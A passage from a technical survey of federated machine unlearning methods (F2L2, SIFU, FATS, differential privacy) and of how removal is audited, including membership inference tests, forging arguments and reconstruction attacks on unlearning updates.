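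The second is a dataset for estimating the curvature. Jin and colleagues assume that one trustworthy client will never ask for removal, and let that client act as the server. *Client-free federated unlearning via training reconstruction* (Fu, Jia and Ruan, 2024) also avoids contacting clients, but Tran and colleagues list it among the methods that use auxiliary datasets.

Jin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected squared distance between the corrected parameters and those from retraining the linear model:

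$$4\Delta + \frac{4\xi}{B\beta} + \frac{4\,\lVert G_R - G_p\rVert^2}{\lambda^2}$$

The first term is the error that federated training leaves, and the second comes from solving for the Newton step in random batches. In the third, $G_R$ and $G_p$ describe the curvature on the remaining clients' data and on the trusted client's data, and $\lambda$ is the smallest curvature on the trusted data. The proof assumes that every client's data come from the same distribution, an assumption that keeps the third term small. Hospitals with different patients would break this assumption, and the server couldn't measure by how much because it can't compute $G_R$. The method adds no noise to cover the remaining difference, so the limit on distance does not by itself give the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ guarantee.

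The most practical version keeps a large pretrained image model fixed and trains only a linear layer on top. Jin and colleagues had one client plant a backdoor in all its images. The backdoor worked on 94 per cent of marked flower photographs and on 70 to 80 per cent of marked images in two larger collections. After the Newton step, it worked about as often as random guessing, while accuracy on clean images stayed around 90 per cent. Both results were close to those from retraining. They also ran 27 membership inference experiments but judged the test unsuitable because the linear model had memorized so little. The experiments therefore show that F2L2 removes a distinctive pattern, but they provide little evidence about ordinary private examples.

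### Going back to an earlier model

A server that saves the shared model after each round can return to a version from before the departed client had much effect. *Sequential Informed Federated Unlearning* (Fraboni, Vidal and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for this, SIFU, in which the server keeps a running limit on how far each client could have moved the model:

$$\Psi_k(t) = \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} \rho^{\,t-s-1}\,\lVert \Delta_s - \Delta_s^{-k}\rVert$$

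Here $\Delta_s$ is the average update in a round, $\Delta_s^{-k}$ is the average without client $k$, and $\rho$ is the largest factor by which one round of training can multiply the difference between two models. When client $k$ leaves, the server finds the latest saved model for which $\Psi_k$ is below a chosen threshold and adds random noise to it in proportion to the threshold. The remaining clients then continue training from the noisy model.

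In the two-hospital example, leaving out B changes each round's average by 1, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The limit for B is therefore 1 after one round, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three. These limits equal the distance between the shared model and the one A would have trained alone. With a threshold of 1.5, the server would go back to the model from the end of round two. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 7.3, far more than the parameter's value of 3. The noise is so large because B is half the federation, and one client among thousands would have much smaller limits.

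The strength of the guarantee depends on $\rho$. For a bowl-shaped loss, $\rho$ can be below 1, so old contributions fade. In a deep network, it can exceed 1. If it is 1.1, a contribution from the first of 100 rounds is multiplied by about 12,500, and the server would have to go back almost to the beginning of training.

SIFU stores only one number per client per round, along with the saved models. To calculate that number, the server needs access to each client's update when it arrives, so the method is incompatible with ordinary secure aggregation.

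### Exact removal by limiting who takes part

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Efficient and Provable Federated Unlearning*, object that noise gives only an approximate guarantee. Their method, FATS, is exact and needs a record of which clients took part. In each round, the server picks a few clients at random, and each trains on a few random examples. If a client who was never picked asks for removal, the server does nothing, because the model already has the same probability distribution as one trained without that client. If the client was picked, the server goes back to the model saved just before that client's first round and retrains from there, picking only from the other clients.

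The method saves work only if most clients are never picked. A setting $\rho_C$ limits the chance that any one client was involved, and with $M$ clients and $R$ rounds the server picks

$$K = \frac{\rho_C M}{R}$$

clients per round. The whole training run therefore has only $\rho_C M$ places. With 1,000 clients, 50 rounds and $\rho_C = 0.5$, the server picks ten clients per round and fills 500 places. Ten hospitals would get five places between them, which is far too few.

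A second setting, $\rho_S$, does the same for single examples. The formulas imply that training uses $\rho_S$ times the total number of examples, counting repeats. Any value below 1 therefore limits training to less than one full pass through the data, whereas deep networks normally get many, and the guarantee depends on this limit. Tao and colleagues prove that training approaches a good solution only to within an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho_S M N}$, where $N$ is the number of examples per client, so the method suits federations with a lot of data.

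Phones already come close to these conditions. In Google's run for Japanese, about three quarters of the available phones never contributed, so removal requests from their owners would need no change to the model. But the saving disappears as requests accumulate. If ten random owners request removal, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one contributed, and the server would then have to retrain from the earliest round that any of them joined.

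In the simplest version, the server stores one bit per client to record whether it ever took part, and each client stores one bit per example. When a removal request arrives, the server retrains from scratch if the corresponding bit is set. This requires the server to recognize the client, which Google's older system could not do. A phone could instead keep its own bit and report it with the request, and the server would still not need to see any individual update.

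On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, FATS on average took less than half as long as retraining for every request, even at its slowest setting. Across six datasets, a membership attack scored between 48 and 53 per cent after unlearning with FATS, compared with 48 to 50 after retraining.

Nguyen and colleagues also reported an attack score of 55.7 per cent for FATS, compared with 50.0 for retraining. FATS is an exact method, so a correct implementation cannot leave more trace than retraining under the same procedure. Either their implementation differed from the published method, or the gap comes from comparing FATS with a model trained by ordinary federated averaging.

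### Limiting everyone's influence in advance

User-level differential privacy avoids removal altogether by making sure that no client ever has much influence. In each round, every client shortens its update to a maximum length $C$ if it is longer, and the server adds random noise to the total:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{K}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_t^k \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert\Delta_t^k\rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, z^2C^2 I)\right)$$

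An update of (3, 4) has length 5, so with $C = 1$ the client sends (0.6, 0.8). The noise, with strength $z$, hides whether any one client took part. This gives a guarantee in the same form as the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ definition of approximate unlearning, and the server already satisfies that definition if it leaves the model unchanged after an erasure request. The server needs no records or returning clients, and it doesn't need to see individual updates, so the method is compatible with secure aggregation.

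The strength of the guarantee then depends on $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, one client's data can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the factor is nearly 3,000, which is a very weak guarantee. The guarantee also weakens as more people leave, since removing ten clients together multiplies $\varepsilon$ by ten. Because $\varepsilon$ can't be zero, a person who demands complete removal doesn't get it.

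The loss of accuracy depends mainly on the number of clients per round. For a model with $d$ parameters, the noise in the average update has a length of about $zC\sqrt{d}/K$, while the useful part has a length of at most $C$. With $z = 1$ and the 1.4 million parameters of Gboard's next-word model, the noise is about 2.4 times the largest possible signal with 500 phones per round, and about a quarter of it with 5,000. Over thousands of rounds, much of the noise cancels out while the signal does not. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2018) found that with enough users, the main drawback was extra computation rather than lost accuracy.

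If ten hospitals trained a ResNet-18, the noise would be more than 300 times as large as the largest possible signal, and the model would probably learn nothing. The hospitals could instead limit the influence of single patients by adding noise inside each hospital, where there are thousands of patients to average over.

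## Testing whether removal worked, and what it can leak

The easiest way to test whether removal worked is to measure the model's accuracy on the forget set, but this means little without a retrained model for comparison. Stronger tests need data and computing power that most federations don't have. Unlearning can also expose the data it removes, because the change it makes to the model depends on that data.

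### Why low accuracy proves little

A model can misclassify an example and still carry its influence. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) tried to remove images from a small CIFAR-100 network by raising the loss on them and then training on the retain set. In one test, most of the forgotten images came from classes that the retain set lacked. Accuracy on the forgotten images fell to about 2.5 per cent, probably close to what retraining would give, yet an attacker could tell better than chance which images the network had trained on.

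Matching the retrained model's accuracy isn't enough to show that removal worked either, as Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*. If the unlearned and retrained models each label 80 of 100 forgotten photographs correctly, but make their 20 mistakes on different photographs, they disagree on 40.

The comparison also needs a retrained model, and an operator who could train one would have little reason to unlearn. Researchers can train one because they keep the data, but a developer who has lost the retain set can't. A federated server usually lacks the forget set too, so it can't measure the model's accuracy on that set. The departing client can measure it, but doesn't know what accuracy to expect, because that depends on how similar the other clients' data are.

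Some tests avoid retraining. The ZRF score compares the unlearned model with a random network, which is the wrong target for most examples. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that definitions based on a retrained model are generally impossible to audit. It proposes a statistical independence condition that an auditor can check on outputs. Combined with a limit on lost performance, this condition implies approximate unlearning.

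### What each kind of test can detect

Most of the evidence for the methods in earlier sections comes from three kinds of test:

| Test | What the tester needs | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | The forget set and a retrained model | Large errors in either direction | Differences on individual examples |
| Membership test | The forget set and similar unseen examples; for strong versions, many retrained models | Examples the model memorized | Anything a stronger attack would find, and influence shared with other data |
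| Planted backdoor | A trigger in the data before training | A distinctive pattern that survives | Ordinary influence, which has no trigger |

A backdoor is the easiest of these checks for a client to use alone, but planting one makes the model worse for everyone, and its disappearance may have little to do with whether the client's contribution was removed. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, distillation also weakened backdoors that the server had not tried to remove. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work showing that a dishonest provider can game such checks, presumably by, for example, suppressing the trigger and leaving the rest of the client's influence in the model.

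Membership tests measure privacy more directly, but a failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak. This could be true of the attack Graves and colleagues used, which had a recall of zero.

### Membership tests tailored to each example

Most unlearning papers use one attack for all examples. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) compared such an attack with one that treats each example separately.

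Treating each example separately helps because some examples are much harder than others. Suppose models that never saw an unusual photograph of a cat give "cat" a probability of about 0.2, while models that trained on it and then unlearned it give about 0.5. An attack that uses a single threshold of 0.7 for every example would classify the photograph as absent from the training data in both cases. An attacker who knows both typical values can do better.

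To learn them, the attacker trains many shadow models, some that unlearned the example and some that never saw it. The attacker converts the probability $p$ of the correct label into $\ln(p/(1-p))$ and fits a bell curve to each group. If $o$ is the converted value from the model under attack, the estimated chance that this model unlearned the example, assuming even odds beforehand, is

$$\frac{\mathcal N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)+\mathcal N(o;\mu_n,\sigma_n^2)}$$

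where $u$ marks the curve for models that unlearned it and $n$ the curve for models that never saw it. For the cat photograph, the two means are 0 and −1.39. If both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.45, the estimate is about 94 per cent.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They made 40 unlearned versions of each network, 10,240 in total, each with a different forget set of 200 images from the same class. Half served as shadow models and half as targets. Before unlearning, both the ordinary and the tailored attack were right more than 78 per cent of the time. After unlearning with SCRUB or with a method that makes the network sparse, the ordinary attack's accuracy fell below 55 per cent, close to chance. The tailored attack's advantage over chance was two to three times as large.

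The methods ranked in much the same order under the stronger attack. An attack that takes little compute may therefore be enough to show which of two methods is better, but not whether either protects people well.

The same group fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 texts to be forgotten, split equally among random strings, private facts such as a person's salary, and false or hostile answers. After unlearning, the tailored attack was still right at least 80 per cent of the time on all but the random strings. The random strings were best protected after two epochs of further training on the other data. By the tenth epoch the attack worked as well as before unlearning, because the model had started giving the strings suspiciously low probabilities.

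Different examples therefore need different stopping points. Hayes and colleagues tried dropping each string from unlearning once its probability had fallen to the level expected from a model never trained on it. But unlearning the other strings often lowered its probability further, and the attack was still correct more than 75 per cent of the time.

Naderloui and colleagues tested especially vulnerable examples instead of random ones. They report how many forgotten examples an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of unseen ones. Against a method based on gradient ascent, the figure was at least 20 per cent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and up to 54 per cent for short word sequences in a language model. Guessing would give 1 per cent. An attack that identifies 20 per cent of forgotten examples and clears 99 per cent of unseen ones has an average accuracy of only 59.5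 per cent, which could look reassuring even though unlearning has largely failed for the people whose data is in that 20 per cent.

Unlearning can also expose people who never asked to have their data removed. In the image experiments by Hayes and colleagues, SCRUB and the sparsity method made more than half of the retained examples easier to identify as training data. Hayes and colleagues suggest that further training on the retain set encourages the model to memorize it. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect for one of the three methods it tested, while another made both forgotten and retained data harder to identify. Most of the federated methods rely on the remaining clients for repair training, so removing one hospital's influence could leave the other hospitals'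 patients more exposed, though none of these studies tested this in a federation.

### The same parameters without the data

Even a stronger attack can only search for traces of the removed data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that examining a model's parameters can't prove an example was removed, because training could have produced the same parameters with or without it.

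The argument relies on the fact that each training step uses the average gradient of a batch. In the one-parameter model, a batch containing 2 and 6 pulls the parameter towards their average, 4. A batch containing 3 and 5 produces the same update, whatever the parameter's starting value. If someone asks for the 6 to be removed, the developer can argue that there is nothing to do, because the same model could have come from data without it.

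Two batches rarely give a neural network exactly the same update, but their updates can be very close. Thudi and colleagues call replacing one such batch with the other "forging". They prove that as batches grow, the probability that one dataset can forge training on another from the same source approaches 1, because the averages of large batches all approach the same value.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on LeNet5, a small network, with MNIST. For each step whose batch contained a chosen image, they drew random batches from the other images and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the resulting parameters were about 0.000001 away from the originals. Drawing all the replacements from only 1,000 images still kept the distance below 0.0001. Smaller batches gave larger errors. These distances are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the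 length of the original updates, which may all be tiny late in training.

Forging also undermines training logs as evidence. Suppose a developer claims to have retrained and submits the saved parameters and the batch used for every step. An auditor reruns the steps and checks that the results match, but has to allow a small error because results vary slightly across hardware. A developer who has kept the original log can replace the few batches that contained the forgotten example, leave the parameters unchanged and pass the check. To find those batches, a dishonest developer would need the same index that amnesiac unlearning uses.

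The argument doesn't show that the example had no influence. Exact unlearning compares how likely two procedures are to produce each model, and a model can be possible under both but much more likely under one. Thudi and colleagues reply that a developer could also choose the batches so that these probabilities match. But that would change the training procedure, which the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ definition holds fixed. The definition therefore remains valid, but an auditor can't tell from one finished model whether it is satisfied.

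### Checking the procedure instead

Thudi and colleagues conclude that a claim of unlearning needs both a procedure designed to remove an example's influence and evidence that the developer ran it. They suggest verifiable computation for the evidence, which is a way to prove that a computer ran a particular program on particular data. A developer could still run the program on forged batches, so auditors would also need some control over where the data came from. The checks would probably cost too much for individual users, but a regulator could carry them out.

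Google's newer federated system provides part of what such an audit requires, because outsiders can verify which program its processors are running. When the departing client does the unlearning, as in FedQUIT, the client's own device would have to provide that proof.

Proof that the right program ran is useful only if the program works. In the two-hospital example, an auditor could confirm that the server had correctly subtracted hospital B's ten updates, but the model would still be at −3, while retraining gives 2. The procedure also needs a guarantee that its result will be close to that of retraining, such as the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ condition.

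Experiments can't confirm such a guarantee, but they can refute it. Sarmasarkar and colleagues set aside 4,500 CIFAR-100 images. In each run they trained a network on the other images plus a random half of these, and then unlearned that half. An auditor who saw only the unlearned model guessed which images had been in training. If the unlearning had worked, the choice of half should have made no difference. The more guesses are right, the larger $\varepsilon$ must be. They also tested text from Shakespeare's plays, where the data to forget were the lines of particular characters. The table gives the lowest value of $\varepsilon$ consistent with the guesses:

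| Method | CIFAR-100, random images | CIFAR-100, mostly separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on retained data | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Raising the loss, then further training | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Newton-type step with added noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |

The Newton-type method's proof holds only for convex losses. On a deep network with random images, the method had the worst result, so a developer can't rely on the certificate when a model breaks its assumptions. The ranking of the methods also changes from column to column. On Shakespeare, accuracy on the forgotten text was about 56 per cent in nearly every setting, although the bounds ranged from 0.17 to 16.

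The large values apply to about 2,250 images removed together. Spread evenly, a value of 80 would be about 0.04 per image, so it doesn't mean that any one image is badly exposed.

Two methods whose proofs do cover deep networks had far lower bounds, close to zero for one. This is encouraging but doesn't confirm their guarantees. The method with the near-zero bound scored about the same even when its designers' formula guaranteed only $\varepsilon = 100{,}000$, which is no protection. The auditor also had to make guesses about six batches of 750 images instead of single images, and by the paper's formula even perfect guesses would have given a bound of only about 3. The gap between the two groups therefore comes partly from differences in testing.

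All these tests require training and unlearning dozens of times on data the auditor controls. A research group can run them on a method before anyone adopts it, but a server with one model and no data can't run them after a deletion request.

### What the change in the model reveals

Even perfect unlearning can expose the data it removes. For example, removing the 12 from 2, 4, 6 and 12 lowers their average from 6 to 4. Someone who knows both averages and how many numbers went into each can recover the deleted number by calculating 4 × 6 − 3 × 4 = 12. Neither average alone reveals it. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) argues that unlearning in trained models likewise gives attackers extra information, which most studies of unlearning and privacy overlook.

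In a federation, the server is well placed to make this comparison. *DRAUN* (Lamri, Alam and colleagues, 2025) assumes a server that follows the protocol but studies what it receives. The server sees the shared model it sent out and the update one client returned after unlearning. It knows the number and labels of the examples the client removed, but not which unlearning method the client used.

The server starts with an image of random noise and simulates the update a client would send to unlearn that image. It tries two versions, one in which the client only raises the loss on the forgotten data and one in which the client also trains on retained data. It then adjusts the pixels thousands of times until the better of the two simulated updates points in nearly the same direction as the client's real update.

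Lamri and colleagues simulated 100 clients and had one of them remove a single image. The table gives the average similarity between the recovered and original images on a standard scale where 1 means identical:

| Images | Halimi and colleagues' gradient ascent | A method that also trains on retained data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| MNIST | 0.93 | 0.76 |
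| FEMNIST | 1.00 | 0.99 |

An older attack designed for models trained in one place did about as well as *DRAUN* against gradient ascent. It failed completely when the client also trained on retained data, which is the case *DRAUN* was built to handle.

These conditions favour the attacker. Recovery worsened when the client removed several images at once, trained for more epochs before sending its update, or used a ResNet-18. Halimi and colleagues designed their method for a client that removes all its data over many steps, so the near-perfect scores for one image and one short update don't apply directly to it.

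Ju, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGD*, give the server a different pair of observations: a client's gradient on all its data before unlearning, and its gradient on the remaining data afterwards. The server first reconstructs the remaining images from the later gradient. It then keeps those fixed and searches for the extra images that would explain the earlier gradient. An enhanced version starts the search from similar public images instead of random noise. The scores use the same similarity scale:

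| Data and network | Earlier attack | *DRAGD* | With public images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Faces, LeNet | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.07 | 0.30 | not tested |

Ju and colleagues describe the faces recovered without public images as a failure, so a score of 0.45 can mean little is recognizable. Using public faces raised the score to 0.88, but some of that similarity may come from features that all faces share, and the paper doesn't report how similar the public images were to begin with.

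The *DRAGD* attack can work even when unlearning is done correctly. A client could retrain on only its remaining data and still expose the deleted examples, because the server needs only the gradients from before and after unlearning. A server that keeps per-client records, as FedEraser and subtraction require, may already have the earlier gradients.

So far, defences strong enough to help much have also damaged the model. Lamri and colleagues tried adding random noise to the unlearning update and deleting its smallest entries. Strong settings of either made the recovered images much worse but also significantly reduced accuracy on both retained and forgotten data, and they judge both unsuitable for practical use. Ju and colleagues propose adding noise only to the most sensitive parts of the gradient, but they give no results for it.

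### The risk for unlearning on the client's device

On-device unlearning is meant to protect the client by keeping the forget set on its device. But in FedQUIT and gradient ascent, the departing client's upload replaces the shared model, so the server receives it separately from the other clients' uploads. A curious server then has what *DRAUN* assumes: the models from before and after unlearning, and the knowledge that the difference comes from data someone wanted deleted.

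Lamri and colleagues did not test FedQUIT. A server could probably simulate it in the same way, because the virtual teacher is the shared model with one output edited. Recovery declined quickly with more images and more training, so if a hospital removed 5,000 images in an epoch of 157 steps, they would probably be hard to recover. A phone with a handful of examples or a hospital that removes one patient's scans would be most exposed, and these clients are also the most likely sources of an erasure request.

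Secure aggregation would help if the client sent its unlearning update in an ordinary round, mixed with the other clients' updates, but averaging would dilute the update, as described earlier. Hospitals could also combine several patients' requests in one update, which would make each scan harder to recover.

### Dishonest requests

The person asking for removal may be the attacker. *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who adds copies of another person's data to a training set and later asks the developer to remove them. The originals stay in the retain set, so even a model retrained from scratch still appears to have been trained on the deleted data. The attacker can then accuse an honest developer of ignoring the request. Slightly altered copies can get past software that looks for duplicates.

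In the federated version, a malicious client returns the shared model almost unchanged in every round and later asks the server to remove everything it sent. Ye and colleagues warn that this could erase what the whole federation has learned. The danger depends on what the server removes. If it subtracts stored updates, a client that returned the model exactly as received has only updates of zero, so removing them changes nothing. If the server instead treats each uploaded model as the client's own contribution, removing it could do serious damage.
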